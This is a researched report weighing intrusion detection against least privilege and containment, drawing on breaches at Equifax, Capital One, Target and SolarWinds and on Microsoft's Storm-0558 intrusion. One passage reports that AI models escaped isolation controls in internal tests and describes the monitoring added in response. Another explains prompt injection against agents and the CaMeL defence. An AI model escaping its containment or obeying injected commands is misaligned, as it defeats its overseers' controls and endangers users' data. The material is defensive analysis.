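# Does Detecting Intrusions Add Protection Beyond Least Privilege and Containment?

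## What restriction and detection do, and what it means for detection to add protection

Organisations protect their machines, networks and data from theft, damage and misuse in two broad ways. They restrict what anyone inside a system can do, and they try to detect intruders and respond to what they find. Both cost money, and detection is no longer needed for any intruder the restrictions stop. So it is not obvious how much detection adds once good restrictions are in place, and the answer probably differs a lot between organisations.

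In this report, restriction refers to two main kinds of limits, least privilege and containment. Least privilege means giving each user, program or AI model only the access it needs, or "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks" in the words of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *least privilege*. Containment means isolating a program, for example in a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) or on a separate network, so that whatever goes wrong inside cannot spread.

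Detection means watching activity for signs of intrusion or misuse and raising an alarm that a person or system acts on. In *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), NIST distinguishes software that only reports a possible incident from software that can also try to stop it. Both count as detection, as long as the action is a response to an alarm.

### One intrusion, from entry to theft

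The 2017 breach of Equifax, one of the three big US credit-reporting companies, went through every stage at which these defences can act. *Data Protection* (2018), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructs the breach from company documents and interviews.

In early March 2017 a US government team publicised a flaw in Apache Struts, a common package for building web applications. Equifax circulated the warning to its administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have installed the fix never received it. A network scan a week later missed the flaw. By then outsiders had already found it on the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit files. Attackers entered through that portal on 13 May. Prompt patching would have kept them out. Security teams also try to leave fewer such openings by hardening their machines,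 which means enforcing secure settings and removing unneeded services and access.

Once inside, the attackers found usernames and passwords stored in plain text and used them to get from the three databases behind the dispute portal to 48 unrelated ones. Least privilege applies here, because the portal should not hold credentials for unrelated databases. Containment applies too, because Equifax had not separated its databases from one another. It also had not capped the number of queries, and the attackers ran about 9,000.

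The attackers then sent the data out in small pieces over encrypted web connections. Equifax had a device for inspecting such traffic, but a digital certificate the device needed had expired about ten months before the breach, and encrypted traffic had gone uninspected since. On 29 July, an administrator doing routine checks renewed the certificate. Once inspection resumed, the administrator noticed commands that were not part of normal operations. Equifax then blocked the internet addresses behind the commands, saw more suspicious activity, and took the portal offline the next day.

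The dwell time, or the time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery, was about 76 days. By then the attackers had reached personal data on at least 145.5 million people. The Equifax breach shows where restriction and detection each act, but because both failed, it is a poor guide to which was worth more. If the databases had been separated, the attackers might have reached only three of them. If the certificate had been valid, Equifax might have detected the intrusion and ended it in May, and the lack of separation would have mattered much less.

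### When an alarm counts

Equifax's device watched the network. Many organisations also run endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on individual computers that records activity, raises alarms and can block actions. NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026), a US government list of requirements for such products, calls for a record of logins, newly started programs and newly created files, and for controls that let an analyst quarantine a machine or a malicious file and stop a running program. The alarms go to a security operations centre (SOC), the staff and tools that review them. An organisation that lacks the staff can buy managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside team watches the alarms and responds to them. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) treats this kind of outsourcing as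 an ordinary way to staff the work.

An alarm protects nothing until somebody acts on it. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, investigated an intrusion at a large federal agency in 2024. Attackers got in on 11 July through GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, using a flaw that had been public for 11 days. On 15 July the agency's EDR flagged a tool that the attackers were using to relay their traffic, and nobody saw the alert. The attackers broke into a second GeoServer on 24 July and reached a database server by way of a web server that had no EDR at all. On 31 July the EDR raised alarms on the database server. This time the SOC noticed, cut the server off and called for help. (Security staff call that step "containing" the server. It belongs to response, since it follows the alarm, whereas a sandbox is in place before any attacker arrives.)

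The detection rate is the share of real intrusions that raise an alarm. It doesn't measure whether defenders catch the intruder in time to limit losses. The agency's EDR raised an alarm on the fourth day, so the intrusion counts as detected, even though the defenders did not catch the intruder for another sixteen days.

NIST defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, including a login attempt or a software update, so even a small organisation produces a very large number of them. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. The base rate is the share of all events that are real intrusions. Because the base rate is tiny, precision, the share of alarms that are real intrusions, can be low even for a good detector.

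Detection software typically gives each user or event a suspicion score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. In *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007) model the scores with exponential distributions, which makes the detection rate equal to the false-alarm rate raised to a power between zero and one. Better detectors have lower powers. At a power of 0.25, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a detection rate of 32%, and increasing the false-alarm rate to 10% raises the detection rate only to 56%.

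### The value of detection as a quantity

The marginal value of detection is the loss that detection prevents, less its cost, given the restriction already in place. As a formula:

marginal value = N × p × d × r × L − C

N is the number of attempted intrusions a year, and p is the chance that one gets past restriction. L is the loss from an intrusion that the defenders do not interrupt. If an intrusion gets past restriction, d is the chance that the defenders detect it in time, and r is the share of L that they avoid by doing so. C is the yearly cost of detection, including staff hours spent on false alarms.

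If an organisation faces 1,000 attempts a year, with p at 5%, d at 40%, r at 60%, L at $200,000 and C at $1 million, then 50 attempts get past restriction. The defenders catch 20 of them in time and save $120,000 on each, or $2.4 million in all. After paying for detection, the organisation is $1.4 million better off.

If it now tightens restriction until p is 0.5% and changes nothing else, five attempts get through and the defenders catch two. Detection then saves $240,000 but costs $1 million. A better detector could at most break even, because catching all five intruders and preventing all losses would save $1 million.

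That result depends on L being modest. With p still at 0.5%, detection pays for itself once L passes about $833,000. Much larger losses can justify detection even behind very strong restriction. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Suppose L is $1 billion and restriction lets only one attempt in 100,000 succeed. At 1,000 attempts a year, that is one success a century. The expected saving from detection is still $2.4 million a year, the same as in the leaky organisation with small losses.

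Nobody can check a figure like one in 100,000 against experience. If the true chance is one in a million, the saving drops back to $240,000 and detection loses money again. For very large losses, the decision can depend on a number that is close to a guess.

Other terms are easier to estimate. CISA's red teams play the attacker at an organisation's request, and how far a team gets before anyone reacts gives direct but rough evidence about d, though only for that attacker and those defenders. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one such exercise, in which the team worked against a critical infrastructure organisation for about three months, first trying to stay hidden and then trying to provoke a response.

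Multiplying averages also assumes that the intrusions defenders catch are typical. If a detector mostly catches clumsy attackers who would have taken little, the saving is smaller than the product suggests. Both p and d can also change when attackers learn what defenses they face.

### Substitutes and complements

In the worked example, restriction and detection are substitutes, because good restriction leaves little loss for detection to prevent. The yearly losses below exclude the cost of both defences.

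| | No detection | With detection | Saved by detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak restriction (p = 5%) | $10 million | $7.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Strong restriction (p = 0.5%) | $1 million | $0.76 million | $0.24 million |

Restriction and detection can also be complements, where each makes the other more valuable, if restriction slows intruders enough for someone to catch them. Had Equifax separated its databases, the attackers would have had to break into them one at a time, and each failed login or odd connection could have set off an alarm. Suppose such restriction lowers p only from 5% to 4% but raises d from 40% to 60%. Detection then saves $2.88 million, compared with $2.4 million under the weaker restriction.

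This effect is easily reversed, though, because walls between databases also reduce what an intruder can take. If L falls from $200,000 to $150,000 in the same example, detection saves $2.16 million and the two are substitutes again. In the original example d × r is 0.24, and it can never exceed 1, so slowing intruders down can multiply detection's saving by at most a little over four. Restriction that cuts successful entries tenfold will therefore reduce what detection saves, unless L rises. The two are most likely to be complements where restriction does little to keep intruders out but slows them down a lot once they are in.

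Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu define these ideas precisely. They measure the value to a firm of having only a firewall (a filter on traffic at the edge of a network), only an intrusion detector, or both, compared with having neither. The two technologies are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, with any negative value counted as zero. They are substitutes if the pair is worth no more than that sum but at least as much as the better technology alone. They conflict if the pair is worth less than the better one alone.

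If the organisation in the top row of the table counts as having no meaningful restriction, strong restriction alone is worth $9 million, detection alone $2.4 million and both together $9.24 million. They are substitutes, because together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu set the price of the technologies at zero. Subtracting detection's $1 million cost leaves the pair worth $8.24 million, less than restriction alone, so on these figures buying the detector is a mistake.

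Measuring this in the real world would take the same four groups of organisations: those with neither defence, restriction only, detection only, and both. For an organisation that already has good restriction, the marginal value of detection is the difference in losses between the restriction-only group and the group with both, less the cost of detection. Comparing that difference in losses with the difference between the group with neither defence and the detection-only group shows whether the defences are substitutes or complements. Comparing all organisations that have detection with all those that don't cannot establish either, because those with detection may also have better restriction. Organisations also don't end up in the four groups by chance, since those that expect attacks have more reason to buy detection. Those that have detection will also record intrusions that others never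 notice.

### Why AI developers face the same choice

A compromised model is an AI model that acts against its developer's or operator's intent, whether because of tampering, hijacking or its own training. An AI control program is the set of safeguards a developer uses to try to prevent serious harm even if its model is compromised. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in 2026 the company's own models got past controls meant to isolate them during internal tests. OpenAI responded by strengthening both restriction and detection. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, it put untrusted code into stronger sandboxes and added monitors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false,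 they must pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, so the cost C grows with every model the company runs. The sandbox may already stop nearly everything, but a single escape could cause a very large loss, so the designers of a control program have to decide how much monitoring is worth paying for.

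## The case for spending on restriction first

If a system blocks an action, nobody needs to detect it, read an alert or respond before the damage spreads. In the 2024 intrusion at a US federal agency, EDR flagged the attackers' relay tool on the fourth day, but nobody saw the alert. If the server had allowed only approved programs to run, the tool would probably never have started. Those who favor spending on restriction first think most intrusions are like this one.

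### Permission rather than exclusion

The argument is older than commercial intrusion detection. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, includes least privilege among its eight design principles, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check if someone suspects misuse. Tight permissions therefore also make an investigation less work.

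Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, is to base access "on permission rather than exclusion", so that the system refuses whatever nobody has approved. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. Someone wrongly left off a list of permissions can't work, and administrators soon hear about it. If a list of prohibitions leaves something out, the system lets it through, and normal use gives nobody a reason to notice. This is a good argument for denying by default, but it doesn't cover lists of permissions that are too generous, which cause no complaints either.

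Saltzer and Schroeder also considered relying on a reliable record of break-ins instead of preventing them. They thought this could work when knowing about a loss makes it harmless, as when an army learns that the enemy has its battle plan and draws up another. But they noted that computer systems rarely used the approach, because a clever attacker who has broken in can erase the record. They didn't think restriction was sufficient, either. They wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and that concentrating narrowly on protection mechanisms could lead to false confidence.

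Thirty years later Marcus Ranum, who had built early firewalls, made the case much more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). The first idea on his list is "Default Permit", or allowing everything except what someone has thought to block. The second is "Enumerating Badness", or keeping lists of known threats, and he put intrusion detection among the products built on it. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer, while a typical antivirus package listed more than 75,000 viruses, and analysts counted 200 to 700 new threats a month. It is easier to list the 30 programs and let nothing else run.

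Ranum describes a client with an online banking site who wanted to divert known attacks and let other traffic through. He persuaded the client to instead list every correctly formed web address on the site and send all other requests to a locked-down server that held only images and error pages. He reports that the site held up well for years, which is encouraging but is one anecdote from the person who gave the advice.

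Executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list what should run. He answered that a chief technology officer who has no idea what the technology is doing can't plan capacity or disaster recovery either. That is a fair point, but 30 programs on one person's machine is an easy case. A software company whose engineers run newly written code every hour has no stable list to enforce.

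Ranum's target is also narrower than detection as a whole. In 1994 he wrote log-analysis software that discarded every entry he knew to be uninteresting and alerted the administrator to the rest. This was a form of detection based on a list of normal activity, and it found errors he would never have thought to look for. His argument therefore counts against detectors that match known threats, and much less against those that look for departures from a well-understood routine, which is easier to define on a tightly restricted system.

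### The Australian estimate

The best-known figure supporting spending on restriction first comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Its *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012) says that at least 85% of the intrusions ASD responded to in 2011 used unsophisticated techniques that four measures would have mitigated if adopted together. The measures are letting only approved programs run (application whitelisting), patching applications, patching operating systems, and minimising administrative privileges.

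Only the first and last of these are restriction in the sense of least privilege. The other two repair flaws, and the agency gave no separate figure for either pair. The 85% therefore supports spending on prevention in general, but it doesn't show how much least privilege achieves alone.

The 85% figure is a judgement by staff who looked at intrusions they had handled and concluded that the four measures would have helped. They didn't run an experiment or compare organisations with and without the measures, and the 2012 document gives neither the number of cases nor the test for counting a case as mitigated. An earlier version, quoted by the website OODA Loop, used the same percentage for intrusions in 2010 and described them as preventable. The agency's *'Top 4' strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, which explained why the measures had become mandatory for government agencies,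 applied the percentage to intrusion techniques instead. A share of techniques is different from a share of intrusions, because one technique can account for hundreds of intrusions.

A bigger problem is that the agency could only count intrusions that somebody had noticed, and skilled attackers are harder to notice. The true share that the four measures would have stopped is therefore probably lower. Attackers also had little reason to use better techniques while simple ones worked. The agency was fairly careful, and promised protection only against "low to moderately sophisticated" attempts.

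Even a much lower figure would still matter a lot. In the earlier worked example, 50 intrusions a year got past weak restriction and detection saved $2.4 million. If the four measures stop 85% of those intrusions, 7.5 a year remain and detection saves $360,000, well short of its $1 million cost. Detection would pay for itself only if the average remaining intrusion cost at least about $556,000, rather than $200,000. That is possible, because the attackers who still get in are more capable and may take more, but defenders will probably also catch fewer of them.

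The Australian Signals Directorate also ranked detection against other measures. Its *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014) graded 35 measures and ranked them by effectiveness, drawing on the agency's incident response and its security testing of government networks. Its later list, *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents*, dropped the ranks and kept the grades with small changes. They now run from "essential" to "limited".

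| Measure | Type | Rank in 2014 | Later grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-listing of programs | Restriction | 1 | Essential |
| Restricting administrative privileges | Restriction | 4 | Essential |
| Intrusion detection on individual computers | Detection | 8 | Very good |
| Dividing the network into zones | Restriction | 10 | Excellent |
| Disposable sandbox for risky activities | Restriction | 14 | Very good |
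| Central, automated log analysis | Detection | 15 and 16 | Excellent |
| EDR | Detection | Not listed | Very good |
| Intrusion detection on the network | Detection | 33 | Limited |

No detection measure has the top grade, so an organisation following the agency's suggested order would start on detection only in the second round. Below the top grade, restriction and detection measures are mixed. In 2014 detection on individual computers ranked above dividing the network, and the later list gives EDR the same grade as a sandbox. The ranking supports doing a few particular restrictions first, but offers little support for completing every restriction before buying any detection. Cost also matters. The later list rates continuous log analysis and response as "very high" cost, both to set up and to run, and EDR as only "medium".

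Allow-listing also has a high upfront cost, according to the agency, which expects some resistance from users because wrongly blocked programs stop their work. *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014), a longer guide with the same title from the Cyber Security Operations Centre, answers the complaint about complexity more practically than Ranum does. Administrators first run the software in a logging-only mode to build an inventory of the programs people use. They then enforce the list in stages, starting with senior executives, who are likely targets and run few programs. The guide also recommends blocking users from system tools that attackers commonly use to explore a network, because an attacker who needs only approved programs can get around the list.

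The 85% figure describes Australian intrusions from about fifteen years ago and is too old to use in a budget calculation today. The later list, known as the Essential Eight, expanded the four measures to eight and gives no percentage. In October 2026 the agency launched a successor, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials* describes as separate sets of guidance for office IT, industrial systems and cloud services. The agency had acknowledged the limits of "prescriptive technical controls", according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), and now gives organisations more freedom in how they reach each goal. These changes don't show that the original measures stopped working, and insurance data also link hardening and privilege management to fewer losses.

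### How well sandboxes hold

The evidence for containment is closer to engineering. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson, Reis and colleagues, 2008) describes how Google's browser runs the code that interprets web pages in a sandbox, separate from the code that can access a user's files. Barth and colleagues estimated the benefit by taking a year of published flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari and working out which part of the new design each would have affected. Of the 54 most severe flaws, the kind that let an attacker run any code, the sandbox would have contained 38, or about 70%.

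This is a count of flaws, and attackers choose which ones to use. Once a sandbox contains 70% of them, the other 30% become more valuable, as do flaws in the sandbox itself. In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported that spies had escaped Chrome's sandbox on computers at Russian organisations after staff did nothing more than click a link. Defenders of sandboxing reply that an attacker now needs two flaws instead of one, and that the second is expensive. Like Saltzer and Schroeder, they also argue that the barrier should be small and simple enough to inspect line by line, which nobody can do for a whole browser.

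Research on sandboxes is weaker than their wide use might suggest. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* (Maass, Sales, Chung and colleagues, 2016) reviewed a decade of papers from five leading security and systems conferences and found no agreed definition of a sandbox. Researchers usually made narrow, testable claims and backed them with proofs, benchmarks and case studies. But when they argued for security in words, the arguments were often ad hoc, and they had hardly studied whether people could use the sandboxes. The lack of usability research is a serious gap for anyone relying on containment, because staff will switch off a sandbox that gets in the way of their work or fill it with exceptions.

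### Capital One's firewall role

The 2019 theft from Capital One, a large US bank, is probably the clearest case for least privilege. The bank kept customer data on Amazon's cloud service, where a server can be assigned a role that gives it a set of permissions and temporary credentials for using them. One of the bank's servers ran a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, found that the firewall's configuration let outsiders relay requests through it. She used it to obtain the server's credentials from the internal address that supplied them.

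According to the FBI's criminal complaint, Thompson then used one command to obtain the credentials, a second to list the bank's storage folders, and a third to copy their contents. A file she posted online listed more than 700 folders. Capital One had encrypted the data, but the stolen access also let her decrypt it. She took records on about 106 million people, mostly from credit card applications. The bank later paid an $80 million regulatory penalty and a $190 million settlement with customers.

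A firewall has to inspect web traffic and perhaps write logs, but it has no obvious reason to list every folder or read credit card applications. If the firewall's role had lacked those permissions, Thompson could still have stolen its credentials, but she could have done very little with them.

Detection could have worked here too. According to the complaint, the firewall's role did not normally list folders, so an alarm on that command would have had very few false positives. Capital One had the logs but learned of the theft almost four months later, from an outsider's email. But anyone who knew enough to set that alarm also knew enough to remove the permission, which would not have required anyone to monitor for alarms. When an action is never legitimate for an account, forbidding it is nearly always better than watching for it. Detection is more useful when the same action could be either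 legitimate or theft.

Organisations leave many needless permissions in place. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that people and programs had used only 2% of the permissions granted to them in 2023, and rated half of the granted permissions high-risk. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin, Hanna and colleagues, 2011) analysed 940 phone apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need, partly because developer documentation was poor.

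Defenders of least privilege take such figures as evidence that restriction is practical. If 98% of permissions are unused, an organisation can remove most of them without interrupting anyone, and software can find the candidates from usage records. This argument is stronger than the critics' claim that the figures prove nobody follows least privilege, but it has two limits. Some unused permissions are for emergencies, such as restoring a database after a fire, and an administrator who trims by usage will remove those as well. The number of permissions also doesn't measure risk. Removing 97 harmless permissions and keeping the one that reads customer files would greatly reduce the count but leave those files just as exposed.

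### Agents that read untrusted text

Many AI agents read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and also have permission to act for their users. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides a command in an email, for example, and hopes the agent obeys it. Filters for malicious text catch many familiar attacks but have generally failed against attackers who adapt to them.

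The programmer Simon Willison argues that an agent becomes dangerous when it can read private data, is exposed to text from strangers and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents an injected command from stealing the data. One objection is that useful work often needs all three. An assistant that answers email, for example, is of little use if it can't read the inbox or send a reply.

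CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to keep all three abilities while restricting how they combine (Debenedetti et al., 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*). Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
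2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Nothing in the notes can add a line.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, a second model reads them and returns the value. This model has no tools, so a command hidden in the notes gives it nothing to act with.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels.
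5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against written rules. One rule might allow a document to go only to people who already have access to it.

The last two steps matter because a fixed plan doesn't stop an attacker who can edit the notes from replacing Bob's address with their own. The program would still send exactly one email, but it would go to the attacker. Under CaMeL, the rule blocks that email or the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

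On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also processed a little under three times as much text. Seven percentage points is a modest loss for an agent that moves money, though the benchmark's tasks mostly suit a plan made in advance. CaMeL struggles with a request such as "do what this email asks", because the planner has no access to the email. It also needs someone to write its rules. And whenever the interpreter requires a user's approval for an action, the request works like an alarm, and a user who sees too many will start approving them out of habit.

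The design reduces performance much more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, since they normally decide each step after seeing the result of the last. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design by having the planner write a complete plan, with branches for what might appear, before the agent sees anything. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could also alter the screen to steer the agent into a valid but wrong branch of the plan.

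CaMeL's guarantee covers only what an agent does with its tools, so a poisoned document can still produce a false summary that misleads readers. The design also assumes that the planning model is not compromised. A compromised model can write a harmful program from an innocent request, and only the rules on tool calls can block that program.

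## The case that restriction fails and detection must catch what gets through

Every restriction, such as a rule on tool calls or a list of approved programs, depends on somebody getting it right in advance. People who put more weight on detection expect some restrictions to be wrong and nobody to know which ones. Security staff call this attitude "assume breach".

The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier is probably the best-known advocate of this view. In *A Personal Message from the Author*, he says he changed his mind in April 1999. Until then he had thought of security as avoiding threats, and saw any threat he couldn't avoid as a defeat. He came to think of it as managing risk, where detection and response are "just as important as prevention" and the aim is to shorten the time an organisation is exposed.

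Schneier's simplest argument, in *Network Security. Its Not About the Technology*, is that no bank ever says, "Our safe is so good, we don't need an alarm ..." That is true, but break-ins are easier to detect at a bank. A burglar needs time to open a safe, while the Capital One thief needed only three commands. Anyone in a vault at night is clearly an intruder, but someone using a stolen password can look just like an employee. Schneier also had a commercial interest, since he had founded a company that sold security monitoring. He did warn customers that installing an intrusion detector and giving an administrator a pager wasn't monitoring.

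The argument is that restriction can fail because software has an undiscovered flaw, because someone set it up wrongly, or because an intruder has stolen a legitimate user's access. With stolen access, the restriction works as designed and lets in whoever holds the credential. Usually nothing breaks when this happens, so an organisation without detection keeps relying on a defence that has already failed and has no reason to repair it.

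It's hard to dispute that restriction sometimes fails, but that alone doesn't make detection worthwhile. An intruder skilled enough to get past good restrictions may also be able to avoid the detectors. In *The Future of Incident Response* (2014), Schneier describes security as a combination of protection, detection and response. He calls the first two imperfect even in the best circumstances, which leaves response to make up the difference.

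US government guidance on "zero trust" starts from the same assumption. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) tells organisations to assume that an attacker is already inside, and so never to trust a request merely because it comes from their own network. CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (version 2, 2023) divides the work into identity, devices, networks, applications and data, with "visibility and analytics" running across all five. Most of the resulting work is restriction, with systems checking each request separately and granting as little access as they can. Assuming a breach is therefore as good a reason to divide a network into small parts as to watch it, and the guidance does not support buying detection instead of tightening access.

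### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several investigators have linked to the Chinese government, read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, interviewed Microsoft, several victims and rival cloud companies for the official account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

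When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a small file that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, made in 2016, and used it to sign its own tokens. Two restrictions should have made the key useless. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but stopped replacing its consumer keys that year, after the manual replacement process contributed to a large outage. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the email service checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too. Because both restrictions failed, the group could read essentially any mailbox on the service.

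Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but the US State Department did because its SOC had written a detection rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule compared the applications reading the department's mailboxes with those that normally read them, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. On 15 June 2023 the department's staff saw odd patterns of access, and the next day the rule raised several alarms. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

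The known intrusion had begun on 15 May, a month earlier, and perhaps before that, since Microsoft's logs went back only 30 days. State noticed the intruders in its own mailboxes much sooner. It told the FBI that they had been there from 13 to 20 June, which puts the first signs about two days after they arrived. But they stayed for several days after the alarm and took about 60,000 emails from the department. State couldn't cancel Microsoft's key, and Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices, before working out on 26 June that they were forging tokens. The Board gives conflicting dates for the key's cancellation, but Microsoft had shut the group out by about 27 June.

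Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to the people whose mailboxes it had lost. This is good evidence that the alarm ended access the group valued and wanted to keep. Without State's detection rule, the group would probably have kept reading mail for weeks or months, perhaps through the Commerce Secretary's visit to China in late August. Few if any of the other victims had bought the log, and the Board heard that few organisations with access to it analysed it in detail. State's staff had three years of experience with this kind of problem.

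### A second phone at FireEye

The SolarWinds campaign got past restriction through an ordinary software update. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing networks. Intruders tampered with the process that built Orion from its source code, so customers received a backdoor along with a genuine update. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it from March 2020 onwards by following standard security advice to install updates promptly. The intruders went further into only a small share of those networks, which The Washington Times (2021) put at nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

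One of them was FireEye, a security company that investigates breaches. In late November 2020 its systems raised an alert because an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. The *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) describes what followed. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked anyway and found that the employee had not registered a new phone. More than 100 people then worked on the investigation almost around the clock. After exhausting nearly every other lead on how the intruders had got in, they took apart the company's entire copy of the SolarWinds software and found the implant.

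FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published how to detect the implant on 13 December, less than three weeks after the alert. But by then about nine months had passed since the first tainted update, and the intruders had been inside FireEye's own network for "several months", according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network*. They were active for only a few hours at a time and took tools FireEye used to test its customers' defences.

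At a February 2021 hearing, published as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2022), the chairman, Mark Warner, asked whether the government would still be unaware of the intrusion if FireEye had not found it and come forward. His Republican counterpart, Marco Rubio, thought the operation might still have been running. Without FireEye, the intrusion probably would have stayed hidden at least until the hearing, about two months after FireEye's disclosure, because nobody else had found the implant in their own networks in nine months. The same fact weakens the case for a typical organisation to buy detection, because nearly all of the thousands of customers with the implant learned of it from somebody else, even though many had security teams and expensive detectors.

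### Alarms that nobody used

Target, a large US retailer, had also bought a detector from FireEye. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach. Committee staff relied on press reports and outside analyses while Target was still investigating, so the details are less certain than those of Storm-0558.

Intruders stole a password from a refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing and project management. They entered the network on 12 November 2013 and somehow reached the payment terminals in the stores, which suggests that Target had not properly isolated the terminals from the systems its suppliers used. By 30 November they had infected most of the terminals with software that copied card details as customers paid.

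Target's antivirus software flagged suspicious behaviour on one of its servers around 28 November. On 30 November the FireEye system raised urgent alerts about programs the intruders had installed to send the data out, and it raised more on 2 December when the intruders updated them. Target had switched off the option to delete such programs automatically, and its staff did not react. The alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought Target's team might have taken it for a false alarm.

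The card data began to leave on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alert. Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December, and the company removed most of the malware on 15 December. By then the thieves had the details of 40 million cards and other personal information on up to 70 million customers. Schneier, in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014), blamed the company's incident response. That seems right, but it makes little difference to a buyer which part of the system failed. Target's detector raised its alarms early, but d in the formula for marginal value was still zero, and removing the detector would have changed almost nothing about the theft.

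Equifax had the opposite problem in 2017. Its staff acted on what they saw, but they couldn't see the intrusion until they replaced an expired certificate on an inspection device, and they saw signs of it that same day. This is about as close to an experiment as a real breach gets, because the device and the intruders were the same before and after the replacement. It suggests but doesn't prove that a working device might have caught the intruders in May, because by July they had run thousands of queries, and a first visit would have left fewer signs.

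The device also let through traffic it could not read, a kind of failure that Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about in 1975. If it had blocked that traffic, the dispute portal would presumably have stopped working and someone would have renewed the certificate within hours. Proponents of assuming breach argue that restriction can fail without anyone noticing, but detection at Equifax also failed unnoticed for about a year.

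| Breach | Restriction that failed | Signal | Who acted | Time taken | Probable course without the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 (2023) | Microsoft kept an old key valid and accepted it for business email | Unusual applications reading mailboxes | State Department, then Microsoft | At least a month to notice, then about 11 days to shut the group out | Weeks or months more of stolen email |
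| SolarWinds (2020) | SolarWinds did not protect its build process, and customers trusted the update | A second phone on an employee's account | FireEye | About nine months to notice, then under three weeks to warn the public | The campaign continues into 2021 |
| Target (2013) | A contractor's access led to the payment terminals | Antivirus and FireEye alerts | Nobody, until the Justice Department called | 30 days from entry, about 14 from the first alert | Much the same theft |
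| Equifax (2017) | The portal lacked a fix, and nothing separated the databases | Odd commands in encrypted traffic | An administrator who renewed the certificate | 76 days to notice, then one day to take the portal offline | More theft, until an outsider noticed |

Two of the four detectors exposed an intrusion that restriction had not stopped and others had not noticed. Equifax's worked only at the end, and Target's did not work at all. Even in the two successful cases, the intruders had already taken a good deal before they were detected. Judging how typical these delays are would require statistics on dwell time, not four famous examples.

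### The missing restrictions

Those who favour restriction can reply that each of these breaches also depended on a missing restriction. The official investigators largely agree. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Microsoft intrusion "should never have occurred", and found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the House Oversight Committee's announcement of the results of a 14-month investigation by its Republican staff, called that breach "entirely preventable". The Senate Commerce Committee's staff suggested that Target could have let only approved programs run, and let servers send files only to approved addresses. Either measure might have stopped the theft without anyone reading an alert.

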